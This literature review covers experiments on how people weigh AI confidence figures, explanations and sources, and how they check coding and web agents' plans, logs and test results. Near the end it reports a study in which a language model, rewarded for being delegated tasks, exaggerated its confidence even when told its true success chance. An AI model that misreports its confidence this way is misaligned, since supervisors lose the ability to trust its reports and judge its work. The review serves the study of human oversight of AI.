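In most research on AI advice, an AI proposes an answer to a question and a person accepts it or gives a different one, whereas a passenger who hears a car explain its braking has no decision to make. The experimenters know the right answer to every question and can recruit hundreds of people online.

Judging AI advice is simpler than supervising an agent. The person considers one question at a time and doesn't have to notice a problem while busy with something else, or take over halfway. Results on how people interpret stated confidence and when they bother to check an explanation should carry over to a supervisor who reviews an agent's work. They are much weaker evidence of whether a supervisor would notice a report in time to act on it.

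### Better calibrated trust, same accuracy

In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) had 72 people predict whether someone in 1994 census records earned more than $50,000 a year, using eight facts such as age, education and occupation. After 20 practice cases, participants made their own prediction on each of 40 more and then chose between it and the AI's. Half of them also saw how many times out of ten the AI was right on similar cases, and these figures closely matched its real success rates.

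Participants who saw the AI's confidence figure chose its prediction more often when the figure was above 80%, while those who didn't see it chose the AI's prediction about equally often at every confidence level. The pattern also held when participants had to decide whether to leave a case to the AI without seeing its prediction, which is closer to delegating a task to an agent. But final predictions were no more accurate when participants saw the confidence figure.

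The likely reason is that participants could not predict better than the AI when it was unsure. They were right in 65% of cases and the AI in 75%, and on average they were less accurate than the AI at every level of its confidence. Cases that were hard for the AI were also hard for people. Always choosing the AI's prediction would therefore have been a good policy, and the confidence figure could help participants do better than that only if they also knew which of their own predictions were good. Half the participants were told the person's marital status, which the AI lacked, but this made no significant difference. A supervisor is in the same position if they would also fail the tasks an agent is likely to fail.

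Nine more people saw a bar chart instead of a confidence figure. The chart explained the AI's prediction by showing how far each fact had pushed it towards a high or low income. Zhang and colleagues thought people might take a chart without long bars as a sign of a doubtful prediction. But these participants chose the AI about equally often whatever its confidence, and their accuracy didn't improve. A modest effect could easily go undetected in a group of nine, but the confidence figure made a clear difference in a group of the same size, so the chart probably had less influence than the figure.

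### Explanations that raise acceptance

A much larger experiment tested whether a confidence figure with an explanation helps people more than the figure alone. Many earlier studies found that explanations improve decisions, but the AI in those studies was usually far more accurate than the people. In one study of fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 51% of the time, the AI 87%, and people with the AI's help 75%. When the AI is that much more accurate, people can raise their accuracy just by accepting more of its answers.

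*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) avoided this problem by choosing tasks on which people and the AI were about equally accurate. Its 1,626 participants either judged whether 50 reviews of beers or books were positive or negative, or answered 20 questions from a law-school admission test. The AI was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the law-school questions. Some participants worked alone, some saw the AI's answer and its confidence, and the rest also saw an explanation, which was a short written argument for law-school questions and highlighted words or phrases that supported the answer for reviews.

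On all three tasks, people who saw the AI's answer and confidence did better than either people or the AI alone. For beer reviews, they were right 89% of the time, compared with 82% for people alone and 84% for the AI. Explanations didn't significantly improve accuracy on any task. An explanation of the AI's answer tended to make people more accurate when the AI was right, but it made them less accurate on beer reviews and law-school questions when the AI was wrong.

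With book reviews, however, explaining the AI's wrong answers raised people's accuracy by 5 percentage points. Most people could spot those mistakes unaided, and Bansal and colleagues suggest that participants learned to rely on the AI less after seeing it make obvious errors. So an explanation doesn't always make a wrong answer more persuasive, and its effect may depend on how well people can do the task themselves.

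The researchers also tried presenting arguments for both the AI's first and second choices whenever its confidence was below the median. For each kind of review, the 25 low-confidence cases included seven of the AI's eight mistakes, so it made sense to raise doubts there. People agreed with the AI less often in these cases, but their accuracy didn't rise significantly.

Among people judging beer reviews, however, 70% of those who saw highlighted phrases chosen by a human expert said the AI's help was useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only its confidence. A developer who relied on these ratings would conclude that the explanations worked.

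### When checking takes less effort than the task

Checking an argument about a law-school question takes about as much thought as answering the question. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people weigh the effort of checking against its benefits, and that explanations fail when they save too little effort. Their argument is close to Fok and Weld's about verifiability, but it also implies that the same explanation will help more on harder tasks.

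In five experiments with 731 people, an AI named one of four exits as the way out of a maze and was right 80% of the time. Some participants also saw its route highlighted, and this route went through a wall whenever the AI was wrong. Participants practised with feedback, but in the main part they didn't find out whether their answers were right.

The first experiment, with 340 people, used mazes of 10 by 10, 25 by 25 and 50 by 50 squares. Without explanations, people accepted more of the AI's wrong answers on the medium mazes than on the small ones. Highlighted routes made no clear difference on small or medium mazes. On the large mazes, people with highlighted routes accepted fewer wrong answers and made more accurate decisions overall, so they weren't just rejecting more of the AI's answers.

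In the second experiment, some people got the route as a list of directions ("left, up, right") that they had to trace through the maze. They accepted more wrong answers than people who saw the route highlighted, and about as many as people who got no explanation. Both versions contained the same information, so the difference must have come from the effort of using it. In another experiment, with 114 people, raising the reward for each correct maze from 1 cent to 50 cents also led people to accept fewer wrong answers. This suggests that low-paid online experiments may exaggerate how often people accept an AI's mistakes when a lot is at stake.

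Vasconcelos and colleagues also tried to make the AI's mistakes obvious by turning the route blue after it crossed a wall. None of the 15 people who saw this version accepted a wrong answer. This shows that people don't follow an AI they know to be wrong, but it is of little use to designers, because software that can detect a route crossing a wall could simply reject that route.

These experiments are good evidence against the claim that explanations only make people more trusting, but the mazes were ideal for explanations because every wrong answer came with a visibly impossible route. An agent's mistake may come with an explanation that has no visible flaw, and people can miss even visible flaws, as they often did in Tatasciore and colleagues' vehicle-choice experiment. Like the largest maze, an agent's tasks are often long and tedious to redo. A test that the supervisor can run may work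 like a highlighted route, but a long written account of the agent's work is more like the list of directions.

### Making people think first

Another approach is to delay the AI's answer. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested this with 199 people, who looked at photographs of meals and replaced the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a lower-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. A simulated AI suggested replacements and explained them by estimating the change in carbohydrates and flavour. It misidentified the main source of carbohydrates in a quarter of the meals.

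Some participants saw the suggestion at once, with or without a warning when the AI was unsure. Others had to click to see it, wait 30 seconds for it, or give their own answer first. The researchers call these three delays "cognitive forcing". The table shows how well people identified the main source of carbohydrates:

| | No AI | Suggestion at once | Suggestion delayed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
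| Correct when the AI was right (estimate) | 40% | 72% | 67% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| AI's wrong choice accepted | – | 64% | 48% |

The second row follows approximately from the first and third. It suggests that with a delay, people did about 5 percentage points worse when the AI was right and 19 points better when it was wrong. The delay helped people tell good suggestions from bad ones, but the AI was right three times as often as it was wrong, so the gain and loss nearly cancelled out. The delay would be worthwhile if accepting a bad suggestion did more harm than rejecting a good one. Even with a delay, people did much worse on the AI's mistakes than people who had no AI.

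Participants who gave the AI higher trust ratings accepted more of its wrong choices of ingredient but not significantly more of its right ones, so the ratings were a poor guide to good judgement. Participants also tended to prefer the designs with which they accepted more of the AI's mistakes. A company that chose the most popular design could therefore end up with the one that most encouraged over-reliance.

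The three delays didn't differ significantly in their effects. That matters for agents because answering first would make a supervisor do the work the agent was supposed to save, while a short wait or an extra click would not.

### The wording and length of a chatbot's answer

A chatbot's answer doesn't usually include a confidence figure, so people have to judge its reliability from the wording. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on answers that began with "I'm not sure, maybe it's" 4% of the time, "I'm pretty sure it's" 52% and "I'm pretty confident it's" 84%, although the last two phrases mean almost the same thing. They relied on answers that began with "I would answer it's", which expresses no particular confidence, 68% of the time. A developer who converts an agent's probabilities into phrases should therefore test how people read each one.

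In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked 301 people to read a language model's answer and explanation, then estimate the chance that the answer was right. With the models' ordinary explanations, people's estimates separated right answers from wrong ones only slightly better than chance (AUROC about 0.59 to 0.60). The probabilities that the models assigned internally to their answers did better (AUROC 0.75 to 0.78), so they contained useful information about which answers were doubtful that was missing from the explanations.

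The researchers then varied the confidence and length of the explanations. Some began by stating that the model was sure, somewhat sure or not sure. The shortest consisted of only that sentence, and the longest were full explanations, typically of 64 to 115 words depending on the model. People gave higher estimates when the wording was more confident and when the explanation was longer. The extra length didn't help them judge the answers, since their AUROC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with the single sentence. The models, GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o, are all old now, but the effect of length comes from how people read and may well apply to newer models.

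The experimenters had assigned confident and doubtful wording regardless of the models' internal probabilities. To simulate a model that hedges when it should, they kept only the responses in which the wording happened to match the probabilities. With these responses, people's estimates were better calibrated and better at separating right answers from wrong ones. But participants also answered the multiple-choice questions themselves, and those answers were no more accurate. Most participants knew little about the subjects. When they overrode the model, they were right 33% of the time, compared with 39% for the model on the same questions. As in the income experiment, learning that an answer was doubtful didn't give participants a better one. The warning would be more useful to a supervisor who can run a test, ask an expert or send the task back.

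Hedging can also do harm if it comes at the wrong times. *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) reports that in a 2024 study by Kim and others, people were less confident and less likely to accept answers when the answers were hedged rather than confident. Lower acceptance is an improvement only if the hedges fall mainly on wrong answers.

Poelitz and colleagues tested this in a setting close to supervision. They asked 210 people to judge recordings in which an AI had placed a puzzle piece on someone's instructions. In most versions, participants couldn't see the board and had to rely on the AI's message. When the AI gave its usual messages, they accepted 78% of wrong placements and couldn't tell right placements from wrong ones (AUROC 0.50). When the messages described the piece precisely and the experimenters had added a hedge to those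 for wrong placements, participants accepted 36% of wrong placements and 74% of right ones.

The experimenters knew which placements were wrong, but a real agent would have to decide for itself when to hedge. The model's own uncertainty detected errors barely better than chance (AUROC about 0.55), and hedges based on it could do more harm than good. The forecasts from Kaddour and colleagues' programming agents were mostly little better. People respond strongly when an agent expresses doubt, so an agent that hedges almost at random will lead them to reject good work.

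### Sources and contradictions

Language models usually support an answer with facts or arguments, and some also link to sources. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) separated the effects of explanations and sources. In the experiment, 308 people answered difficult questions with help from a fictional language model called Theta, whose responses the researchers had prepared in advance using real systems. Each of Theta's answers came with an explanation, three sources, both or neither.

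| | Answer only | With explanation | With sources | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 67% | 78% | 73% | 80% |
| Wrong answers accepted | 78% | 83% | 68% | 77% |

Explanations raised acceptance of both right and wrong answers, as in most of Bansal and colleagues' tasks. Sources raised acceptance of right answers by 6 percentage points and lowered acceptance of wrong ones by 10, so they improved people's judgement. Acceptance of wrong answers is high in the first column because the researchers picked questions that most people got wrong unaided, and the wrong answers seemed more plausible than the right ones.

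Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a source. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a source gave the right answer 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had sources but didn't open them. The people who opened sources may have been more careful to begin with, and they spent about twice as long on each question. Most of their answers were still wrong when Theta was wrong, even though the sources were real, relevant and generally accurate. A link to a log or a test result may have the same weakness, because it helps a supervisor only if they open it and understand what it shows.

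Contradictions may also have helped people notice mistakes. One explanation stated that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People accepted 70% of wrong answers with contradictory explanations and 83% of those with consistent ones. This comparison is rough because only three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contained contradictions. Kim and colleagues didn't plant them, so those three questions may have been easier for other reasons. If the effect is real, training a model to write more consistent explanations without making its answers more accurate would make its mistakes harder to notice.

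### Trivia teams with AI teammates

Most participants in these experiments were amateurs at the task, but *AI, Take the Wheel* followed 23 experienced trivia players through a tournament in which their teams could draft any of 16 AI agents. On some questions, an AI teammate could answer alone, and the team had to decide beforehand whether to let it answer or "mute" it for the rest of the game. On others, the players gave an answer, saw two AI teammates' answers, confidence figures and explanations, and then chose a final answer.

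Muting an AI teammate is much like deciding whether to let an agent act without supervision. Eight of the nine teams earned more points by muting than they would have by leaving their AI teammates active, and they captured 79% of the gain available to someone with perfect foresight. But 73% of their muting decisions came later than the ideal moment, often after the AI had lost them points, because players had to lose points to find out how it was performing.

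When teams could see the AI's answers first, their final answers were right 82% of the time, compared with 43% for their first answers and 59% for those of a randomly chosen AI teammate. Someone who always picked the better of the two AI answers would have scored 78%. The question writers had tried to write questions on which people and AIs would have different weaknesses. The income experiment lacked this difference in weaknesses, which probably explains much of the gap between the two results.

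Confidence figures had little to do with this success. An observer coded the reasons teams gave for their decisions. Teams cited agreement between AIs in 55% of cases, their own knowledge in 35%, explanations in 4% and confidence figures in 2%. They were wise to ignore the figures, because decisions based on confidence were right only 52% of the time. The agents came from different developers, so 90% from one didn't mean the same as 90% from another. A supervisor of several agents would face the same problem.

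Agreement could also mislead teams. When one AI repeated a team's wrong answer and the other gave the right one, the team usually kept its wrong answer. Teams abandoned wrong answers 12% more often when explanations cited specific clues from the question. But players also favoured explanations with surface features such as quotations, even though other features better predicted whether an answer was right. These patterns come from nine teams' play rather than a controlled experiment, so the clue-based explanations may have appeared to help only because they accompanied better answers.

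The players improved with practice. When their two AI teammates disagreed, the players' rate of picking the right one rose from 27% to 75% over the tournament.

### Learning to read miscalibrated confidence

A supervisor could also learn to correct an agent's confidence figures, for example by treating a stated 80% as 50%. Li and Steyvers (2026) tested how well people do this in *Learning to Trust*, with 200 participants who completed 50 trials each. In each trial, participants watched moving coloured dots for one second. An AI then named the colour with the most dots and stated its confidence, and the participant judged whether the AI was right. The numbers of dots were equal, so the only useful clue was the stated confidence. The AI was right half the time, and participants found out after each trial whether it had been right.

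Each participant saw one of four kinds of confidence figures. One kind was overconfident, so the best policy was to believe the AI only when its confidence was above 75%. Another was reversed, so the AI was more likely to be right when its confidence was low.

| AI's confidence | Best time to believe the AI | Correct, trials 1–10 | Correct, trials 41–50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Above 50% | 62% | 86% |
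| Overconfident | Above 75% | 55% | 87% |
| Underconfident | Below 50% too, down to 25% | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | Below 50% | 42% | 69% |

People corrected for overconfidence and underconfidence almost completely. At first, those with the overconfident AI believed 62% of its wrong answers, but by the end they believed only 19% and still accepted 92% of its right ones. People found reversed confidence much harder to correct for, and 44% of that group were still right on 60% or fewer of the last 20 trials, compared with fewer than 15% in each of the other groups.

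To explain the learning, Li and Steyvers fitted a model in which a person converts the AI's stated confidence c into a perceived chance v that it is right:

log(v / (1 − v)) = b + w · log(c / (1 − c))

Here b is the person's general trust in the AI, and w is how strongly the person responds to its stated confidence. Someone with b = 0 and w = 1 takes the figure at face value. After each trial, the person compares v with the result g, which is 1 if the AI was right and 0 if it was wrong, and adjusts both numbers:

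b becomes b + α(g − v)

w becomes w + β(g − v) · log(c / (1 − c))

The learning rates α and β depend on the person and on whether the AI was right. With the average starting values, b = 0.60 and w = 0.69, a person reads a stated 80% as 83%. If that answer is wrong, a person with the overconfident group's average learning rates then reads a stated 80% as about 75%. By the end, b had fallen to −1.9 and w had risen to about 2.8, so a person would read a stated 80% as 88% and a stated 60% as 32%. People had learned to trust the AI less overall and to pay more attention to differences in its confidence.

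When confidence was reversed, people who learned the pattern ended with a negative w in the model, meaning they read high confidence as a bad sign. For those who didn't, w fell to about zero, so they had learned to ignore the stated confidence but not to reverse it.

These results are encouraging for an agent whose forecasts are biased but informative, like the overconfident forecasts in the earlier worked example. But the figures in this experiment separated right answers from wrong ones almost perfectly, so someone who knew the best cut-off would have been right 97% of the time. If the figures had an AUROC of 0.6, as many agents' forecasts do, even a perfect learner would be right only about 57% of the time. It would take around 200 trials to be fairly sure that this was better than guessing.

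Participants also got far better feedback than most supervisors do. They learned the truth within seconds, 50 times in about nine minutes, and saw roughly 25 mistakes. An agent that fails one task in 20 would make two or three mistakes in 50 tasks, and the supervisor might not discover them for weeks, if at all. A supervisor who takes over a task never learns how the agent would have done.

People may also learn more slowly when judging an AI's general accuracy across different tasks. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) had 240 people use the same simulated AI, whose accuracy varied by task, to check grammar, plan travel and answer questions about images. Participants changed their estimates of its accuracy in the right direction, but only about half as much as the evidence justified. They also carried their opinions from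 one task to the next, so someone whose estimate was 10 points higher at the end of one task began the next with an estimate 3 to 4 points higher. Some carry-over is reasonable when people know nothing about the new task, but an agent that edits text well may be poor at planning a trip.

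## People checking the work of AI agents

An agent takes many steps to plan a trip, and a mistake at any of them can spoil the result. The user rarely watches every step. They may see a plan before the work starts, a log of the agent's actions or a summary at the end, and must use these to decide whether to accept the work. Most experiments on such decisions are small, and some used agents that are now out of date.

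### Trusting a plan

He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025), in *Plan-Then-Execute*, gave 248 people an assistant that ran on GPT-3.5 and worked with simulated banking, booking and alarm services. For each of six tasks, the assistant wrote a step-by-step plan and then carried it out. Before it started, people said whether they trusted the plan to produce a correct outcome. Three of the plans were sound and three had flaws. One flawed plan put two currency trades into a single step, and the agent then made only one of them. These are the results for the 63 people who could change neither the plan nor the agent's actions:

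| Task | Plan | People who trusted the plan | Agent's success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two currency trades | Flawed | 89% | 0% |
| Credit-card payment | Flawed | 79% | 78% |
| Television repair booking | Flawed | 90% | 44% |
| Alarm changes | Sound | 94% | 95% |
| Return flights | Sound | 87% | 98% |
| Trip to Japan | Sound | 81% | 6% |

The paper's calibration scores imply that, on average, people trusted 87% of the sound plans and 86% of the flawed ones, so reading a plan barely helped them tell the two apart. Their trust didn't rise and fall with the agent's success rate either.

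He and colleagues scored trust as calibrated when people trusted a plan with top marks for quality or distrusted any other plan. By this measure people were right about half the time, the same as if they had trusted every plan. But the measure leaves out how well the agent carries out the plan. It counts trust in the credit-card plan as a mistake, although the agent usually made the payment correctly. Trust in the Japan plan also counts as justified, even though the agent nearly always chose an itinerary that didn't match the request. Even a perfect judge of plans would have been wrong about that trip, because the error came when the agent carried out the plan.

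Seeing the agent carry out the plan lowered people's trust in the currency trades from 89% to 52%, though it should have fallen to zero.

Some of the other participants could edit the plans, which left the calibration score at about 50% and made all three sound plans worse on average. When people could edit the plan for the alarms but not correct the agent afterwards, its success rate on that task fell from 95% to 75%. Editing raised success on the currency trades, but only from 0% to 10%. Another group approved or corrected each action as the agent worked, which raised success on the Japan trip from 6% to 23%. They could see the itinerary by then and compare it with the request. Neither kind of involvement significantly changed people's answers to a trust questionnaire, and both increased some kinds of mental workload.

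### Planning with coding agents

Current coding agents write much better plans than GPT-3.5, and many can show the plan for approval before they change any code. In *WAYPOINT*, Felder, Cena and Chen (2026) interviewed ten software practitioners about reviewing these plans. Six skimmed plans, limited their time on them or approved them with little review, and five had accepted plans they didn't fully understand. One barely reviewed the finished code because the plan had already described it.

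The researchers then built Waypoint, a tool that makes plans easier to question. A Waypoint plan lists the agent's assumptions and the evidence for each, explains important decisions and the alternatives the agent rejected, and describes how to check each stage of the work. Developers can comment on any part of the plan and send it back for revision. Sixteen developers used Waypoint to plan one new feature for a bookmark manager and used the ordinary planning mode of Claude Code or Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to plan another.

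With Waypoint, developers made 83 separate requests or comments, 20 of them about tests or evidence, compared with 54 and six in the ordinary mode. Average trust was 3.81 out of 5, compared with 3.25, and willingness to let the agent carry out the plan without further changes was 3.88, compared with 3.38. But developers did no better on a short quiz about the code and the plan, although 15 of the 16 thought Waypoint had helped them better understand what the agent would do. Review and revision took 18.0 minutes on average instead of 8.2, and developers might also have trusted the ordinary plans more if they had spent 18 minutes on them.

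The experiment can't show whether the extra trust was justified. The agents implemented all 32 approved plans, and every result passed the researchers' tests of the requested features. So did 16 versions that agents wrote without any plan. By that measure, reviewers had no bad plans to reject. But the tests didn't cover the interface, and one program from an ordinary plan passed them all even though the agent had left out the planned web and mobile changes.

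Felder and colleagues also checked whether agents followed the developers' own requests in the approved plans when writing the code. Agents followed 31 of 33 requests in the Waypoint plans and 11 of 18 in the ordinary ones. The two sets contained different kinds of request, so the gap may not be due to the tool. Still, 7 unfulfilled requests out of 18 is a lot if a developer treats an approved plan as a description of the finished code. Most of the seven concerned tests, final checks or delivery in stages, and a developer could easily overlook their absence in a program that seemed to work.

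### Reading the log of a web agent

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how people check an agent's work after it finishes. The studies used Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser. Its log contains the plan, each action, summaries of groups of actions, and screenshots. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company, and eight people took part in both of the first two studies.

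In the first study, people supervised several tasks at once and could step in at any time. Even so, 16 of the 31 completed attempts at the three set tasks ended with a wrong result. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium. In six runs, the agent couldn't find the youth price and used an estimate. Three people noticed, but none of them got the right answer. In another task, the log listed three items in a shopping cart that contained two, and the participant believed the incorrect count.

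The second study tested shorter accounts of finished work. People caught 39% of wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a written summary linked to screenshots, and 65% with a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The tasks were different for each format, so differences in how hard the errors were to find may explain some of the gap.

For the third study, the researchers added the checklist to the full log and linked each item to the relevant text and screenshots. Twelve new people each judged eight finished tasks, four with the ordinary log and four with the redesigned display. Half of the agent's answers were wrong.

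| | Ordinary log | Redesigned display |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Right answers accepted | 22 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| Average time when catching a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence when accepting a right answer (out of 7) | 5.05 | 4.71 |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer (out of 7) | 3.64 | 4.82 |

The paper reports that overall accuracy rose from 73% to 77% with the redesigned display. The counts in the first two rows, which follow from the paper's averages, show that this small gain came entirely from people accepting two more right answers. They didn't catch more errors, but they found errors about 40 seconds faster.

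The change in confidence is more worrying. With the ordinary log, people were noticeably less sure of the wrong answers they accepted than of the right ones, so they could have used their doubts to decide what to check again. With the redesigned display, they were about equally sure of both. The checklist may have caused this, because it showed a green tick wherever a requirement was marked as met in the agent's log, even if the log was wrong.

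The study had only twelve participants, so its results are not conclusive. The paper reports effects as Hedges' g, the difference between two averages in standard deviations, corrected for small samples. For the time taken to catch an error, g was −0.65, but the 95% confidence interval ran from −1.54 to 0.12, so the display may not have saved any time. For accuracy, g was 0.18, with an interval from −0.52 to 0.94. For the rise in confidence in wrong answers, g was 0.85, with an interval from 0.01 to 1.88, which only just excludes zero.

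Even if all 48 judgements of wrong answers were independent, the results would be consistent with a display that raised the share of errors people caught by 28 percentage points or lowered it by as much. To detect a true gain of 15 points reliably, the researchers would have needed about 160 wrong answers per display instead of 24.

### Why a sensible process persuades people

In the second study, people who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent's process looked reasonable. One wrote that the steps "seem logical, so I would believe it is correct". Such comments were most common among people who accepted errors. People caught the smallest share of errors with the flowchart, which showed the process most prominently.

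Agents often follow a sensible process and still get the answer wrong. Suppose half of an agent's answers are right, and the process looks sensible for 95% of the right answers and 85% of the wrong ones. Seeing a sensible process should then raise a supervisor's confidence in an answer only from 50% to 53%. In the aquarium task, the plan was sound (find the prices, add them up, compare), but one price was wrong. A summary of the main steps leaves out this kind of detail, and a full log makes it hard to find.

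People also tended to check what was easy to check. In the third study, most verified the agent's arithmetic, which can be correct even when the agent has used the wrong prices, and many then missed an error elsewhere.

Looking at the process does help when the error is in the process. One task required checking that a reviewer had a child, and a participant caught an error because the flowchart had no step for this. For other errors, a list of the agent's assumptions is more useful, because it can show that the agent guessed a price or never found a piece of information. Participants liked these lists and sometimes found errors with them. But an agent can list only the assumptions it has recognised. In this research, people wrote the lists by hand from the agent's log, so it is unclear how good lists written by an agent would be.

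### Code that passes its tests

A test result seems to be firmer evidence than a log. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people with at least basic Python skills each complete six short programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, visibly failed the supplied tests in two, and in the other two had a silent defect, which those tests didn't detect. The researchers told participants in the instructions that the tests covered only basic functions. Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples or question the agent.

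Participants fixed 28 (39%) of the 71 silent defects with usable results. In 34 (79%) of the 43 tasks where the defect remained, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their confidence was nearly as high when they had missed a defect as when they had fixed one.

Few of these failures came from not checking at all:

| Stage reached | Tasks (of 71) |
|---|---|
| Checked something beyond the supplied tests | 65 |
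| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that could reveal the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed two more defects by other routes. The largest loss came between the first two stages, where people reran the supplied example or asked the agent to check its own work. One program was supposed to subtract refunds from a customer's bill but ignored them. Rerunning the example or testing a cancelled charge wouldn't necessarily reveal this, but testing a charge followed by an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero. To think of that test, a programmer has to consider how the code might be wrong. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the silent defects and beginners 17%, but people who had used AI agents more did no better.

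Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Longer reviews may catch more errors, but repairing a defect also takes time, so the figures don't show that an extra five minutes of review would help.

Participants may have missed some defects because they reasonably expected defects to be rare. Half of the code that initially passed the tests was defective, but participants couldn't have known this beforehand. Someone whose usual agent makes such mistakes in one task in 20 has little reason to spend ten minutes checking each result. After the first three tasks, the researchers showed participants how their solutions had done. In the second round, participants fixed 51% of silent defects, up from 28%. More of their checks addressed the right risk and they recognised more of the defects, though they didn't check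 more often. Practice could account for some of the gain.

### Keeping reviewers alert

Dissanayake and colleagues looked at whether visible failures, which gave participants an accurate fault report, made them more careful on later tasks. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The researchers suggest that a failure makes people more alert, but only briefly.

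The evidence for this is thin, because the 11 tasks came from only six people. Participants fixed 39% of the silent defects that came before the visible failure in the same round, so if their alertness had simply worn off, their rate should have returned to about that level, not dropped to 9%. Chance or differences between the six people and the rest probably explain part of the drop. Overall, participants did about as well on silent defects after a visible failure as before one.

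Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that supervising agents wears down the skills needed to supervise them. People who approve one request after another stop reading them closely, and people who no longer do the work themselves become worse at judging it. The paper also describes a possible feedback loop in which developers train agents on users' approvals and tired users reward confident summaries that discourage checking. It is a position paper and reports no experiment of its own. The experiments above were too short to test for a loss of skill, since they lasted an hour or two at most for most participants.

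Among other things, it proposes planting known errors in an agent's work to see whether reviewers catch them. This would let an organisation measure over-reliance in everyday work, where nobody otherwise knows which accepted results were wrong. It could also give reviewers the kind of feedback that came before the improvement in the coding experiment. But people who expect planted errors may check more carefully than usual, as one programmer did after suspecting "a trap in the questions". Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that monitoring reviewers is also a form of workplace surveillance, and that employers could use the results to judge staff.

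### The agent's forecast or its track record

None of these experiments gave people a success forecast. A brief search found no experiments that show supervisors a language-model agent's own forecast for a whole task and then measure what they accept. The closest evidence comes from the crater experiment, in which people tended to follow a robot's forecast even when the software had picked it at random. If people treat a coding agent's forecasts the same way, the overconfidence found in tests of those forecasts will lead them to accept bad work.

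Better training might not be enough to make the forecasts honest. In *The Confidence Game*, Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti (2026) model an agent that benefits when a user delegates a task to it but risks its reputation if it exaggerates its confidence. They gave a language model this role and told it the true chance that it would succeed, so that any exaggeration would come from the incentives and not from ignorance. The model still distorted its reports. On real tasks, where it had to estimate its own accuracy, the incentives made its confidence less well calibrated and less informative.

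An alternative is to show people how the agent has performed in tests run by someone else. Rabanser and colleagues hope developers will publish reliability profiles alongside accuracy scores, so that users can make informed decisions. A supervisor could use a measured success rate in the same way as a forecast, although the researchers don't propose the profiles as a replacement for an agent's own forecasts and haven't tested them on users.

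A profile would include how consistently the agent performs when it repeats a task. If p is the agent's success rate over several attempts at one task, its consistency on that task is

(2p − 1)²

and the overall score is the average across tasks. Suppose one agent always completes the same three tasks out of five and always fails the other two, while another completes each of the five tasks in three attempts out of five. Both succeed 60% of the time, but the first scores 1 for consistency and the second 0.04. A record of past results would tell a supervisor exactly which of these tasks to give the first agent. For the second agent, it would give the same 60% for every task.

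The models that Rabanser and colleagues tested were inconsistent, and many were sensitive to changes in the wording of a task. Past results may therefore be only a rough guide, even for the same task, and most tasks people give an agent are new. A display of past results would have to group tasks by type, for example with separate figures for bug fixes and new features. In the household-robot experiment described earlier, the robot's measured success rate on the task itself improved people's predictions, but its record on a similar task did not improve them significantly. The choice of groups could therefore matter as much as the accuracy of the figures.

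Rabanser and colleagues also argue that an agent can be useful despite moderate reliability when a person reviews its work before it takes effect. The protection depends on the reviewer. If an agent's code had silent defects in 10% of tasks and reviewers fixed 39% of them, as they did in the coding experiment, about 6% of the accepted programs would still be wrong.

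## Accidents and everyday use

Most of the experiments described so far lasted no more than a few hours, and the worst outcome was usually a lower score or a simulated crash. Accident investigations and records of everyday use cover people with real habits and much more at stake. But nobody randomly assigned these people to different kinds of report, so the effect of any one report is harder to isolate.

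### The grounding of the *Royal Majesty*

On 9 June 1995, the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* left Bermuda for Boston with 1,509 people aboard. The next evening it ran aground about 10 miles east of Nantucket Island, Massachusetts, and 17 miles from where its officers thought it was. Nobody was hurt, but the damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million.

According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997), the antenna cable of the ship's satellite receiver came loose about an hour after departure. The receiver switched to dead reckoning, which estimates a ship's position from its compass heading and speed. This method ignores wind and current, which pushed the ship west at an average of about half a knot. The autopilot kept steering by the receiver's estimates, and nobody noticed the error for more than a day.

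Several signals could have revealed the problem:

| Signal | Why it failed |
|---|---|
| Chirps from the receiver | They lasted one second, and the receiver was in the chart room, behind the officers' console |
| The letters "SOL" and "DR" on the receiver's screen | They were much smaller than the normal readings, and officers had often seen them before |
| A code marking the data sent to the autopilot as invalid | The autopilot's software didn't check for it |
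| A loud external alarm | The installer never connected one |
| The autopilot's position alarm | It compared two estimates based on the same compass and speed readings |
| The depth alarm | Its threshold was set at 0 metres, the harbour setting, and not the usual 3 |

The officers relied on the position alarm, which sounded when the receiver's position differed by more than 200 metres from the autopilot's own dead reckoning. Once the receiver was using dead reckoning too, the two positions were almost identical, however far the ship had drifted. The hourly positions that officers plotted by hand could not reveal the drift either, because the officers took them from the receiver.

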